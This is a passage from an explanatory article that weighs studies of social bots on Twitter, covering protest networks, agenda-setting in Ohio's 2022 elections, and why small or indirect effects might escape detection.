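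Despite the paper's title, the data can't show that bots weakened anything. A person whose contacts retweeted heavily in June would have had more links to bots and more ties to lose once the protests subsided. The paper describes controlling for people's network position in May, but not for how active their contacts were at the peak. The bot labels make this problem worse. They required a high Botometer score and agreement from a second classifier, but Botometer has often flagged very active people. If many of the "bots" were enthusiastic protesters, exposure to bots partly measures how close someone was to the busiest part of the protest.

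The same team's earlier study of Extinction Rebellion, *Social bots spoil activist sentiment without eroding engagement* (2024), reached the conclusion stated in its title. The two results are compatible, since people can keep posting about a cause while retweeting fewer of the same allies.

### The agenda in Ohio's 2022 elections

Bots may also influence what candidates and journalists talk about. In *Social bots as agenda-builders* (2026), Arceneaux, Anderson and colleagues analysed 935,021 tweets from May to November 2022, when Ohio was electing a governor, a senator and members of the House. The tweets came from 32 campaign accounts, 47 newspaper accounts and members of the public who used election keywords. The team identified about 2,000 bots, according to WHIO-TV.

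The researchers concluded that bots influenced which issues the campaigns, the press and the public discussed and how negatively, with a noticeably stronger effect on the campaigns than on the other two groups. Bots led on five subjects: civil liberties, energy, security, the environment and the election itself. Arceneaux told WVXU (2026) that bots "drove negative tone or salience of issues across every permutation that we analyzed". The paper describes their impact more cautiously as "moderate", in a passage quoted in the University of Florida's *Social bots used in political campaigns can amplify messages and influence sentiment*.

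This evidence is also observational, and bots can post about a topic first without influencing those who post later. If a court rules on civil liberties in the morning, bots may repeat the headline within minutes, while a campaign takes until the afternoon to approve a statement. The bots would then post about the topic before the campaign, even if nobody there had seen their posts. The same caution applies to work by researchers at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, who compared the topics that bots amplified with later partisan news coverage of COVID-19. A more convincing test would use an event that stopped the bots from posting without affecting the news, such as a mass suspension.

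### Effects that these designs would miss

People who think bots matter can reply that the null results come partly from studies too small to detect small effects. To detect an effect of 0.05 standard deviations four times out of five, an experiment with two equal groups needs about 12,500 people in total, roughly eight times as many as Eady and colleagues surveyed. An effect that small could still decide a very close election if it reached enough voters, although the Russian posts were concentrated on people who were unlikely to change sides.

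A more serious difficulty is that bots may affect people who never see a bot's post. If bots' retweets make a politician's view look more popular than it is, everyone who sees the politician's tweet sees the same inflated count. A survey that compares people with and without bots in their feeds would therefore find no difference. Bail and colleagues acknowledge that they could not tell whether the trolls in their study had affected candidates, the media, trust in society or the importance people gave to particular issues.

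Eady and colleagues also raise the possibility that the Russian campaign had its largest effect by convincing Americans that it had worked. Doubts about the 2016 result may have made people more willing to believe claims of fraud in 2020. If so, most of the harm came from news coverage and political argument and had little to do with the trolls' position in the network.

These replies are right about what the studies could not measure, but they are not evidence that the effects exist. The one about false popularity could at least be tested by showing people the same political post with different retweet counts and asking how widely the public shares its view. Even if the count affected their answers, a bot's PageRank would be a poor guide to its influence, because a retweet from an account with no followers raises the count as much as one from a celebrity.
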